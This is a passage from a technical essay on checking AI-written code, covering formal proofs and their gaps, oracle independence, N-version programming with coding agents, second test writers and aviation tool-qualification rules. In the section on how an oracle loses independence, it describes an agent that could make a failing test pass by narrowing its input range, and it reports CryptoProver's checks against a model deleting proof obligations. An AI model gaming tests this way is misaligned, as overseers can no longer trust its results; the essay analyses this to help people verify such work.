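A proof tool can then try to show that the code satisfies this specification for every total t. The proof would fail for the faulty function because of the case t = 100. Nobody would have to choose that input, which is the main advantage of proof over the other methods. But a proof covers only the written specification and the code it applies to. Here the specification requires a fee of 5 euros on a refund of −120, so a repaired function would still charge that fee even with a complete proof.

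The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a good test of these limits from April 2026. It examines lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. This theorem alone covers only the round trip, so a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it too. Lean-zip also has proofs about other parts of compression and decompression.

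The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide from Claude that the code was verified, then had it fuzz the program. Sixteen fuzzers completed nearly 106 million runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs outside the proofs.

One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP file includes the size of its compressed contents, and the program set aside that much memory without checking the number against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program. The proofs omitted the assumption that the size listed in an archive is correct.

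The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program can write far past them. The proofs relied on the assumption that the runtime reserves enough memory. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that time, so it affected many programs besides lean-zip.

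Other projects show the same pattern. According to the blog post, Csmith found no bugs in the verified optimisation steps of the C compiler CompCert, but did find some in its unverified front end. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Keel's developers fuzzed it and BCF's unverified checker with about 64 million altered proof certificates. Keel never crashed or caused a memory error, but the fuzzing exposed five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found.

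The Keel experiment is also a differential test in which one implementation has a proof. The proof makes disagreements easier to interpret, though it doesn't settle them all. If BCF's checker accepts a step and Keel rejects it, either BCF's checker is wrong or the step is valid but outside Keel's specification. The developers read each such step.

A proof about a harness can miss a bug in the library that the harness calls. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example with a library that opens a block of data, reads up to a requested number of bytes and moves its position forward. The harness opens the data, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. A tool correctly proved that this can't crash for any input up to 64 megabytes, but the proof holds only for callers who read once. The library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. With 100 bytes of data,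 the first read takes bytes 1 to 64, and a second read of 64 bytes would run 28 bytes past the end.

A sharper dispute over what proofs cover has arisen in cryptography. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, agrees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs keep appearing in unverified wrappers and interfaces, and says testing is essential for verified libraries too.

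Cryspen also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, responded by reporting three. It said two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. If that is right, the proofs showed that the code matched an incorrect specification. Symbolic Software has a stake in the argument, but the kind of failure it describes is possible.

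Proof tools can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how fuzzing led to 50 repairs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. It also warns that if the compiler for a language with built-in proofs, such as Dafny, produces wrong machine code, the proof about the source code no longer guarantees that the compiled program is correct.

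Some verification projects now test the assumptions behind their proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about code in SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library. The proofs rely on mathematical models of certain processor instructions. The researchers reviewed these models by hand, then checked whether the models and the real instructions gave the same results on the same inputs. The proofs don't cover the library's interface to C programs, so it still needs ordinary tests.

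### How an oracle loses its independence

Any of these methods can end up checking the code against itself, most easily when the property is derived from the code. A model that reads `total > 100` may write "orders above 100 euros ship free", and a property-based test or a proof will confirm this for every total.

Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only properties claimed in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. The agent also had to learn from the callers which inputs to expect, and to treat a failure as a false alarm if the callers rule out that input. These instructions reduce bad reports, which matters when strangers have to read them. But if the comment above `fee` says "free above 100 euros", the agent will adopt the mistake. If it learns the inputs from the checkout code alone, it will leave out refunds, just as a generated harness would.

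An oracle can also lose its independence after a test fails. The same instructions tell the agent to respond to a false alarm by narrowing the inputs, for example by raising the minimum value. If an agent that wrote the Hypothesis test above wrongly dismisses an order of exactly 100 euros as an unrealistic edge case, it can make the test pass by raising the minimum to 10,001 and removing the example. This is the same mistake as changing the expected 0 to 5, but it is harder to notice because the assertion stays the same.

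*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) shows one way to prevent such changes. In its system, CryptoProver, people first supply the top-level requirements, and a model then writes the internal specifications and proofs for existing cryptographic code. Automatic checks reject any attempt to remove something the model has to prove or to edit the protected files. The work took 11.4 hours and cost about $467, so protecting the requirements needn't make the process slow or expensive. A tester can likewise protect ordinary properties and their input ranges by letting only a person change them.

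A second implementation is not independent if it is copied from the first. A model asked to translate `fee` into another language will probably keep the `>`, so the two versions will agree on every input. A model can also copy from code that isn't in its prompt. Claude had no internet access while it wrote the C compiler, but it had learned from a lot of existing software. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, notes in a review for Modular that the project's design documents show detailed knowledge of existing compilers. Lattner sees nothing wrong with learning from earlier work, and it is fine for building a compiler, but it matters for differential testing because the new compiler and GCC may share ideas, and possibly mistakes, though nobody has measured whether they do.

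Translation can cause the reverse problem, in which the two versions differ but people treat them as the same. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, a tool that translates Rust code into a form that a proof tool can handle, and identifies several kinds of gap between the original and the translation. If the translation changes what the program does, the proof is about a different program from the one people run.

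Finally, the code and its oracles may all follow the same wrong requirement. If someone at the shop typed "more than 100 euros" into the requirements by mistake, the second implementation, the property and the formal specification would all agree with the faulty code. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods don't all rely on the same requirement, so the tester would need a source with a different origin, such as the terms customers see, past invoices or the person who set the rule.

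### Which oracle to use

Before relying on any of these oracles, the tester should note where it came from and check that it can fail. For `fee`, that check means running the oracle on a few deliberately wrong versions, including one with the threshold slightly off. The relation "a larger total never has a higher fee" would pass on that version, so the tester needs a stricter oracle.

| Oracle | Situations it suits | Main weakness | On the shipping fee |
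|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | Compilers, file formats and rewritten or optimised code, where a trustworthy second version exists or is cheap to write from the specification | Misses shared mistakes, and needs inputs with one right answer | Finds the fault if the inputs include exactly 100.00 |
| Metamorphic relations | Simulations, optimisation and language tasks, where nobody can easily work out the right output, and pairs of functions that should agree | A true relation may be too loose to notice the fault | "A larger total never pays a higher fee" misses it, but a comparison with `missing` finds it |
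| Property-based tests | Calculations, parsers and data conversion, where the specification gives a rule for a whole range of inputs | The rule or the range may come from the code | Finds the fault if the range starts at 100.00 and the test tries that value |
| Formal specifications and proofs | Small, stable and critical code, such as cryptography or checks inside an operating system, where missing one input could be costly | Leaves out unproved code, the tools and any error in the specification | Finds the fault without choosing inputs, but approves the fee on refunds |

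## Judging whether a second tester is independent

A second set of tests is worth having if it catches faults that the first set misses. When models write both sets, the models may make so many of the same mistakes that the second set adds little. Two testers can differ in four ways, and each difference guards against a separate kind of mistake.

| What differs | What it can prevent | On the shipping fee |
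|---|---|---|
| Context: a new conversation without the first tester's code, tests or reasoning | Copying | The second tester can't take the 5 euros for `fee(100)` from the code |
| Model | Gaps and habits that come from one model's training | One model may try negative totals where another doesn't |
| Method | Faults that one way of checking tends to miss | A proof covers an order of exactly 100 euros without anyone choosing it |
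| Source of requirements | Errors and omissions in the specification | The person who handles returns knows that refunds have negative totals |

Starting a new conversation with the same model changes only the context. Using another company's model changes both the context and the model. But if both models read the shop's rule and write ordinary assertions, the method and the source of requirements stay the same.

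### The arithmetic of shared misses

Take two testers, A and B, and pick a fault at random. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent. It is positive if the testers tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose A misses 15% of faults and B misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the covariance is

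0.5 × √(0.15 × 0.85) × √(0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.054

and both miss about 6.9%, more than four times as many. At worst, A misses everything that B misses. The shared misses then reach 10%, and A's tests add nothing to B's.

Independence can't make up for weak testers. Hamidi and colleagues' best corrected suites missed about 70% of faults. Even if two testers with that miss rate were independent, both would miss the same fault about 49% of the time.

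Testers can miss the same faults without communicating. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain this by the fact that some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are easy and each tester misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each tester misses 25%. Each tester then misses 15% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 2.25% of the faults. The actual figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.25², which is 3.25%. If one tester has missed a fault, the fault is probably hard, so the other tester is more likely to miss it too.

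Repeating the same procedure therefore never does better than independence predicts, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder than others. Two different methods can do better, because a fault that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling. Some students learned to check programs by reading the code and others by running tests, and all then checked two programs with eight planted faults each. The analysis covers 27 code readers and 36 testers.

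| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By one code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| By one tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| By two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| By two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| By one of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| By one of each, from the data | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In the second program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. In both programs, a tester and a code reader together did better than two testers or two code readers. The students did not work in pairs, so the figures for pairs were calculated from their individual results. If one method is much weaker than the other, using the stronger one twice may find more faults than mixing them.

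### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known evidence on shared mistakes is about programs rather than tests. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. This works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have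 produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of those cases.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections that the programming process was casual, the programmers were students, the program was small and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They reply that the critics had used students too, and that their own programs failed less often than the critics' programs with published failure rates. They add that the critics' experiments had not tested for independence, but that a NASA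 study of 20 programs had, and reached the same conclusion they had. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence was false for the program they studied.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even when their wrong answers differed. They reply that a system can't do its job if most of its programs fail, whatever answers those programs give. The objection has some force for differential testing, though, because two different wrong answers would still reveal a problem. The number of joint failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of failures a comparison would miss.

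### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and the same number of tests. They used 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 didn't produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

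Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 handled all one million inputs correctly, while the worst failed on 10,469. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is 29 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

The failures were even more closely related than this comparison suggests. About three-quarters of the expected 115 comes from the worst program, which failed so often that its failures would regularly coincide with others by chance. If failures were independent, we would expect about five joint failures among the Rust programs alone and about three among the Pascal programs. The actual number was 419 in each language.

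Using a different agent system often did not change which inputs a program failed on. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems whose failures the researchers could compare, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie almost in a line. Ron and colleagues also found that the specification is ambiguous about two other conditions, which involve angles. It allows two ways of measuring an angle that are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when the program compares rounded numbers.

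The researchers trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake is better described as an error on a hard passage, because the requirement is unambiguous. Knight and Leveson also thought that ambiguity did not cause the shared faults in their experiment. Rewriting an ambiguous sentence could prevent the disagreement about angles, but preventing the circle mistake requires someone who knows the geometry or works through an example.

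Majority voting still reduced failures. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

Voting removed most of the isolated failures but not the shared ones. The published totals suggest that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle mistake. In any group of three, two of those programs would outvote a correct one. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed, so choosing one of them would have worked better than voting in an average group, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

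This experiment covers one specification, with one attempt for each combination of model and language. Another run might produce different failures, and a different task certainly could.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They chose problems of moderate difficulty and discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

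For each pair of solutions to a problem, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests, the other fails F₂, and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is F₁ × F₂ / T. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests would share 0.8 failures on average. Significantly more failures than expected were shared by 65.9% of the pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases.

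This calculation assumes that every test is equally hard. Some of the excess may therefore come from hard inputs rather than from anything the models have in common, even though the researchers analysed edge cases separately.

Majority voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, those two percentages dropped to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all.

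Using different models helped, but the choice of models mattered. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The researchers did not include the largest models, and contest problems have clearer requirements than most real software.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty solutions to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 solutions showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most failed because they used overall features of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail different tests because of the same misunderstanding.

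### Testing a second tester directly

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared sets of tests instead of programs. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services and their tests, working from a specification with ten requirements for each service. The services handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the specification and faults for the documents and payments service, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote those for bookings, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote those for loans.

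The builder got the specification and a few visible tests, and had up to five rounds to revise its program and its own tests. A verifier, a model in a fresh context, then wrote more tests. The researchers ran every set of tests on 46 versions of the services' reference implementations, each with one small planted fault that the visible tests missed and a hidden set of tests caught. They repeated the process five times for each service.

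The researchers compared five conditions: the builder's own tests and four kinds of verifier. One verifier saw only the specification and the name of the class to test. Another saw the specification and the builder's code. A third wrote tests from the specification, and the researchers froze those tests before showing it the code. The fourth worked in the same two stages but used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Verifiers that saw the code could also add tests for up to six surviving mutants.

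| Tests by | Documents | Bookings | Loans | Average detected | False oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

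Sion and April registered two comparisons before the main experiment. In the first, the two-stage Claude verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. This advantage is statistically significant and also holds on the two services that other models specified. In the second, Claude detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none less often.

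The builder's tests mostly missed behaviour the builder had programmed correctly but hadn't thought to test. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise repeated requests, so a customer who retries a payment isn't charged twice. The specification ties this key to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session. The builder's tests never detected this fault or a similar one, while the two-stage Claude verifier detected them in 6 of 10 opportunities.

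Starting from the specification also helped expose missing requirements. A first-stage verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In all five two-stage runs on the documents service, Claude asked whether the repeat-payment key may be empty. GPT-5.5, the builder and the verifier that began with the code never asked this. None of the verifiers asked whether an administrator may read every document, although Sion and April use this question as an example of a gap. A fresh tester who reads only the shop's rule might therefore ask about refunds, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

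### What the experiment can't separate

Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the experiment measures how well the tests would catch a fault that someone introduces later. It can't show what happens when a builder misunderstands the specification. A fresh session of the same model might misunderstand it in the same way.

The code was correct, which is also why Claude could read it without harm. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, test writers detected fewer faults after seeing the code, but here the code contained no wrong answers to copy.

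The two-stage verifier's advantage may come partly from extra work and from the surviving mutants it received, as well as from its fresh context. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per service per run, and the builder had no chance to spend the same effort on more tests in its original conversation. The verifier given only the specification received no mutants and still averaged 90.6%, which suggests that a fresh context helps, but it too did extra work.

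The comparison between Claude and GPT-5.5 involves one model from each company, so a difference in testing ability could hide any benefit of using another provider. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens. Sion and April acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of provider from that of capability.

GPT-5.5 could still add to the builder's tests, even though both averaged 85.1%. On the booking service, GPT-5.5 detected 91.8% of the faults and the builder detected 84.7%, so GPT-5.5 must have caught some that the builder missed. Sion and April's conclusion that another provider did not help is based on the comparison with the Claude verifier.

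Some faults were hard for every tester. The builder and all three Claude verifiers missed one of the 15 faults in the loans service in every run. GPT-5.5 must have missed it every time too, because it never beat the two-stage Claude verifier on any fault. The builder and a Claude verifier each missed 6.7% of the loan faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.4% of the faults, but both missed 6.7% because they missed the same one.

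A defect in the researchers' test runner also affected the measurements. Some tests use a pytest feature that runs one test function on a list of inputs, but the runner called these functions without inputs, so they failed on every program, including the correct ones. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had initially classed as invalid. The apparent share of invalid tests was 7% to 11%, but only 0.7% to 2.3% of tests contained a false oracle. Most of these required behaviour that the specification left open.

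Running the tests without their arguments didn't weaken the main result, because the researchers had excluded invalid tests when counting detected faults. When they ran the tests properly, the two-stage verifier's advantage over the builder grew slightly. But with the two-stage Claude verifier, a rule that blocks a release whenever any test fails would have stopped a correct program in 14 of 15 cases, compared with eight when the tests ran properly. The builder helped expose the defect when it refused to change its code and reported that the arguments were missing.

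Sion and April also propose a verification contract, which a person would approve before coding starts, but the experiment did not use one.

### Other comparisons between models

Another study of test writers suggests the opposite. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write an initial test suite and then gave the surviving mutants to a critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Both critics started from the same frozen suites, five for each of four Python programs.

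The Claude critic killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants. The OpenAI critic's rate was about 18 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35 points, and its runs cost less than a fifth as much. But a single run accounts for much of the difference, and some of it comes from technical failures, including replies that were cut off. An earlier analysis had found a very large advantage for a critic from another provider, but almost all of it disappeared when Otterson discovered that an output limit had been cutting off the wordier model's replies. The software around the models had distorted the comparison, as it had with Sion and April's faulty test runner.

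The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Otterson's critics received a list of specific changes to catch, while Sion and April's verifiers mostly had to decide for themselves what to test. Each study also compared only one pair of models, so neither can show whether changing provider generally helps.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models read and review 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the work found only slightly more errors in a fresh session than in the original conversation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two fresh reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by the original model and one by another model together found 56.7%.

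The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. Song's records for the original model are also incomplete, and one set was doubtful enough to exclude. Since these models reviewed text instead of writing tests, the results are only indirect evidence about a second tester.

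### Failing together and missing together

Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. measured how often programs give wrong answers on the same inputs, while Sion and April measured how often tests miss the same faults, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

If two programmers misread the shop's rule in the same way, their programs will both fail on an order of exactly 100 euros. Two testers who both understand the rule can still miss the same fault if neither tries an order of 100 euros. Sion and April's builder was in a similar position to these testers, since its code was correct in the cases its tests didn't cover.

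The two problems can also occur together. Knight and Leveson argue that people who choose test data are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make. None of these studies measured how often a program and its tests share a misunderstanding, although that is what a tester would most like to know.

### Choosing the second tester

Giving the second tester a fresh context is the easiest change to make, and reasonable evidence supports it. The second tester should start from the specification, without the first tester's code, tests or explanation. Using the same model is sensible if it is the strongest available, especially when the main worry is untested behaviour. Switching to a weaker model for variety may lose more than it gains.

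A different model is more useful when the second tester has to write another implementation or work out expected results. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that two different models are less likely to give the same wrong answer than one model tried twice. The second model should still be good at the task. Agreement between the two is weakest as evidence on boundary values and difficult passages, so it makes sense to have a person work out a few of those answers from the specification.

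When two methods are about equally good, using one of each is better than repeating either, according to the model of Littlewood and colleagues. A tester with a good set of assertions might therefore add a fuzzer, a property-based test or a careful reading of the code before asking for more assertions. The railway experiment supports this, although its participants were students and nobody seems to have repeated it with language models.

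Testers can also measure the overlap in missed faults on their own project. Suppose they plant 40 faults, and the first suite misses six while the second misses four. If the suites were independent, they would share 0.6 misses on average. If they share three, the second suite has still caught half of what the first missed, which may justify using it. If they share all four, it has caught only two of the six. The planted faults should include some in the behaviour that worries the testers most, since almost any suite looks good on easy faults.

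Planted faults won't reveal a mistake in the specification, because the expected results in both suites come from it. Every experiment described here that compared programs or test writers used one specification per task, so none shows how much a different source of requirements would help. Knight and Leveson mention earlier work in which researchers wrote two specifications independently and compared them before any programming began. The shop could do something simpler and ask the person who handles returns to describe the shipping charges without first showing them the written rule. If the description covers refunds, it will reveal a case that two testers working from the rule could both miss.

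## Deciding what the test results can support

An assessor usually arrives after a model has designed and written a system, the same model or another has written its tests, every test passes, and someone wants permission to release it. The test suite doesn't show whether the test writer had read the code, or whether anyone changed an expected result after a test failed. Standards for safety-critical software have long had rules about who may check a program and when to rely on a tool that does part of the checking. These rules help an assessor decide what else to ask for.

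### Independence in the standards

IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, which means checking whether a product meets its requirements and suits its intended use. The requirements in the current edition (IEEE, 2025) vary with a system's integrity level, a grade for how much depends on the system. *Definition of IV&V*, from Malaysia's government digital department (Jabatan Digital Negara), describes independent verification and validation as work by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer. In practice, the checkers form their own understanding of the problem, choose what to examine, and have a budget that the developer doesn't control.

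Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files. For managerial independence, the builder's software must not start, configure or stop the verifier. In place of financial independence, they require that nobody reward the verifier for the builder's success. A coding agent that launches its own testing agent and writes its instructions fails the managerial condition, even if the testing agent starts with a fresh context.

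DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades programs from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, down to Level E, which has no objectives. It requires projects to meet some objectives "with independence", which broadly means that someone other than the developer does the checking. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the reasoning behind the standard, lists 13 objectives that need independence at Level B. An independent person has to check that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the source code and the compiled program comply with the detailed requirements, and that the tests cover enough of the code. A second set of tests would therefore meet only part of the list.

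DO-178C also has a gap that matters for refunds. Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires projects to show that their requirements are complete, and they warn that one could follow the standard and correctly implement bad requirements. Aircraft makers have a separate safety process to catch such errors. Holloway and Graydon advise against adopting DO-178C alone where developers write their own requirements, as a model does when it designs a system from a short prompt.

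They also found that the standard rarely gives the reason for an objective. The committee behind it broadly agreed on the objectives but not on why each was necessary. This makes it hard to tell from the standard whether a fresh session of the same model should count as "someone else".

### When a tool needs qualification

In aviation, qualifying a tool means showing that a project can rely on it for a particular job. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal user-group paper, explains that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A compiler usually doesn't need qualification, because testing the finished application checks its output.

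By the same reasoning, a project wouldn't have to justify trusting a model that writes code if something independent of the model verifies the code. Tests from the same model are hardly independent. If a different model writes the tests, the project relies on that model instead, so someone has to either check its tests or justify trusting it. The paper predates today's coding agents, so this extends its rule to a case it doesn't cover.

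A tool needs more justification if it could do more harm. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C and its companion on tools, DO-330, as one way to show compliance. These documents define five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, summarises the criteria.

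| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the project also uses its results to justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that only writes tests seems to belong in the bottom row. It moves up a row if the team cites its tests as a reason to skip code review, and to the top row if it can also edit the program.

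According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1, and requires no evidence about the tool's development. But the team would still have to define what the model does reliably and demonstrate it, which is difficult when the model's tests vary from run to run and some contain false oracles. The provider may also replace the model with a new version. For verification tools qualified under the previous edition of DO-178, the FAA expects an analysis of any change to the tool, followed by new verification or requalification.

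For most teams, checking the tests will be more practical than qualifying the model, but running the tests isn't enough. The Forum for Aeronautical Software wants the independent check to include "confirmation of the activity" that the tool took over. If the model derived tests from the requirements, a reviewer has to confirm that each expected result follows from a requirement and that every requirement has a test.

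### Recent statements from regulators

The closest official statement is a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It applies the familiar rule on tool qualification to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention generated tests, and EASA offered it for discussion, not as a binding rule.

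EASA's other recent work mostly concerns AI inside aviation systems. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers systems that learn from data and leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) announced a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but the announcement doesn't mention generated tests. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list "Trustworthy AI tools" as a subject for 2024 to 2027, without details.

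Standards bodies are also working on the subject. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard due at the end of 2026. The ISO appendix seems more likely to help with test generators because, according to EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the group preparing ED-324 deals with aeronautical systems that use AI.

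The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an interim notice about the agency's own use of generative AI. The uses it restricts include citing AI output as direct evidence for a decision. This caution is sensible for any assessor, but it doesn't cover which tests manufacturers may submit.

None of these documents sets specific rules for tests that a model wrote. Until one does, an assessor can reasonably apply the general rule for tools and ask who checked the tests and against what.

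### Fixing the claims before the code exists

Sion and April propose that people agree on the necessary evidence before a model writes any code. Their verification contract lists claims that a test could prove false, the evidence each claim needs, and any open questions. A model may draft the contract, but a person must approve it. In one example, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract's claims include that the service rejects expired login tokens, and its required evidence includes fuzzing the document identifiers and killing every mutant of the access checks.

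A contract for the shipping fee could be very short:

```
Claim 1   Every order of 100.00 euros or more ships free.
Evidence  Tests at 100.00 and 10,001.00, with expected
          results from the shop's rule; a property-based
          test that always tries 100.00.
Claim 2   Every order from 0.01 to 99.99 euros pays 5 euros.
Evidence  Tests at both ends; 10,000 random totals between.
Open      Does a refund, which has a negative total, pay shipping?
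```

The builder can't later adjust these claims to suit its code. If a verifier finds a violation, it gives the builder the input, the result and the claim that failed, but not the test. Withholding the test makes it harder for the builder to write code that passes the test without meeting the requirement.

The verifier then produces an assurance report. It marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and states which techniques support the verdict and how strong their results are. Sion and April deliberately leave out an overall score, because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. The report ends with a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. For the faulty function, it might read:

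```
Claim 1       VIOLATED   fee(100.00) returned 5; the rule requires 0
Claim 2       VERIFIED   both ends and 10,000 random totals passed
NOT VERIFIED  refunds, until someone answers the open question
              whether the checkout calls fee before or after discounts
```

The last line concerns the function's surroundings. Even a correct `fee` could charge the wrong customers if the checkout passes it the wrong total. Sion and April suggest using incidents after release to correct assumptions about those surroundings and to add new claims to the contract.

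The idea is plausible but untested. Sion and April's experiment produced no contracts or assurance reports, and they call for a study of whether such reports help people make better release decisions. A contract would also omit any question that nobody thought to ask.

### The record to ask for

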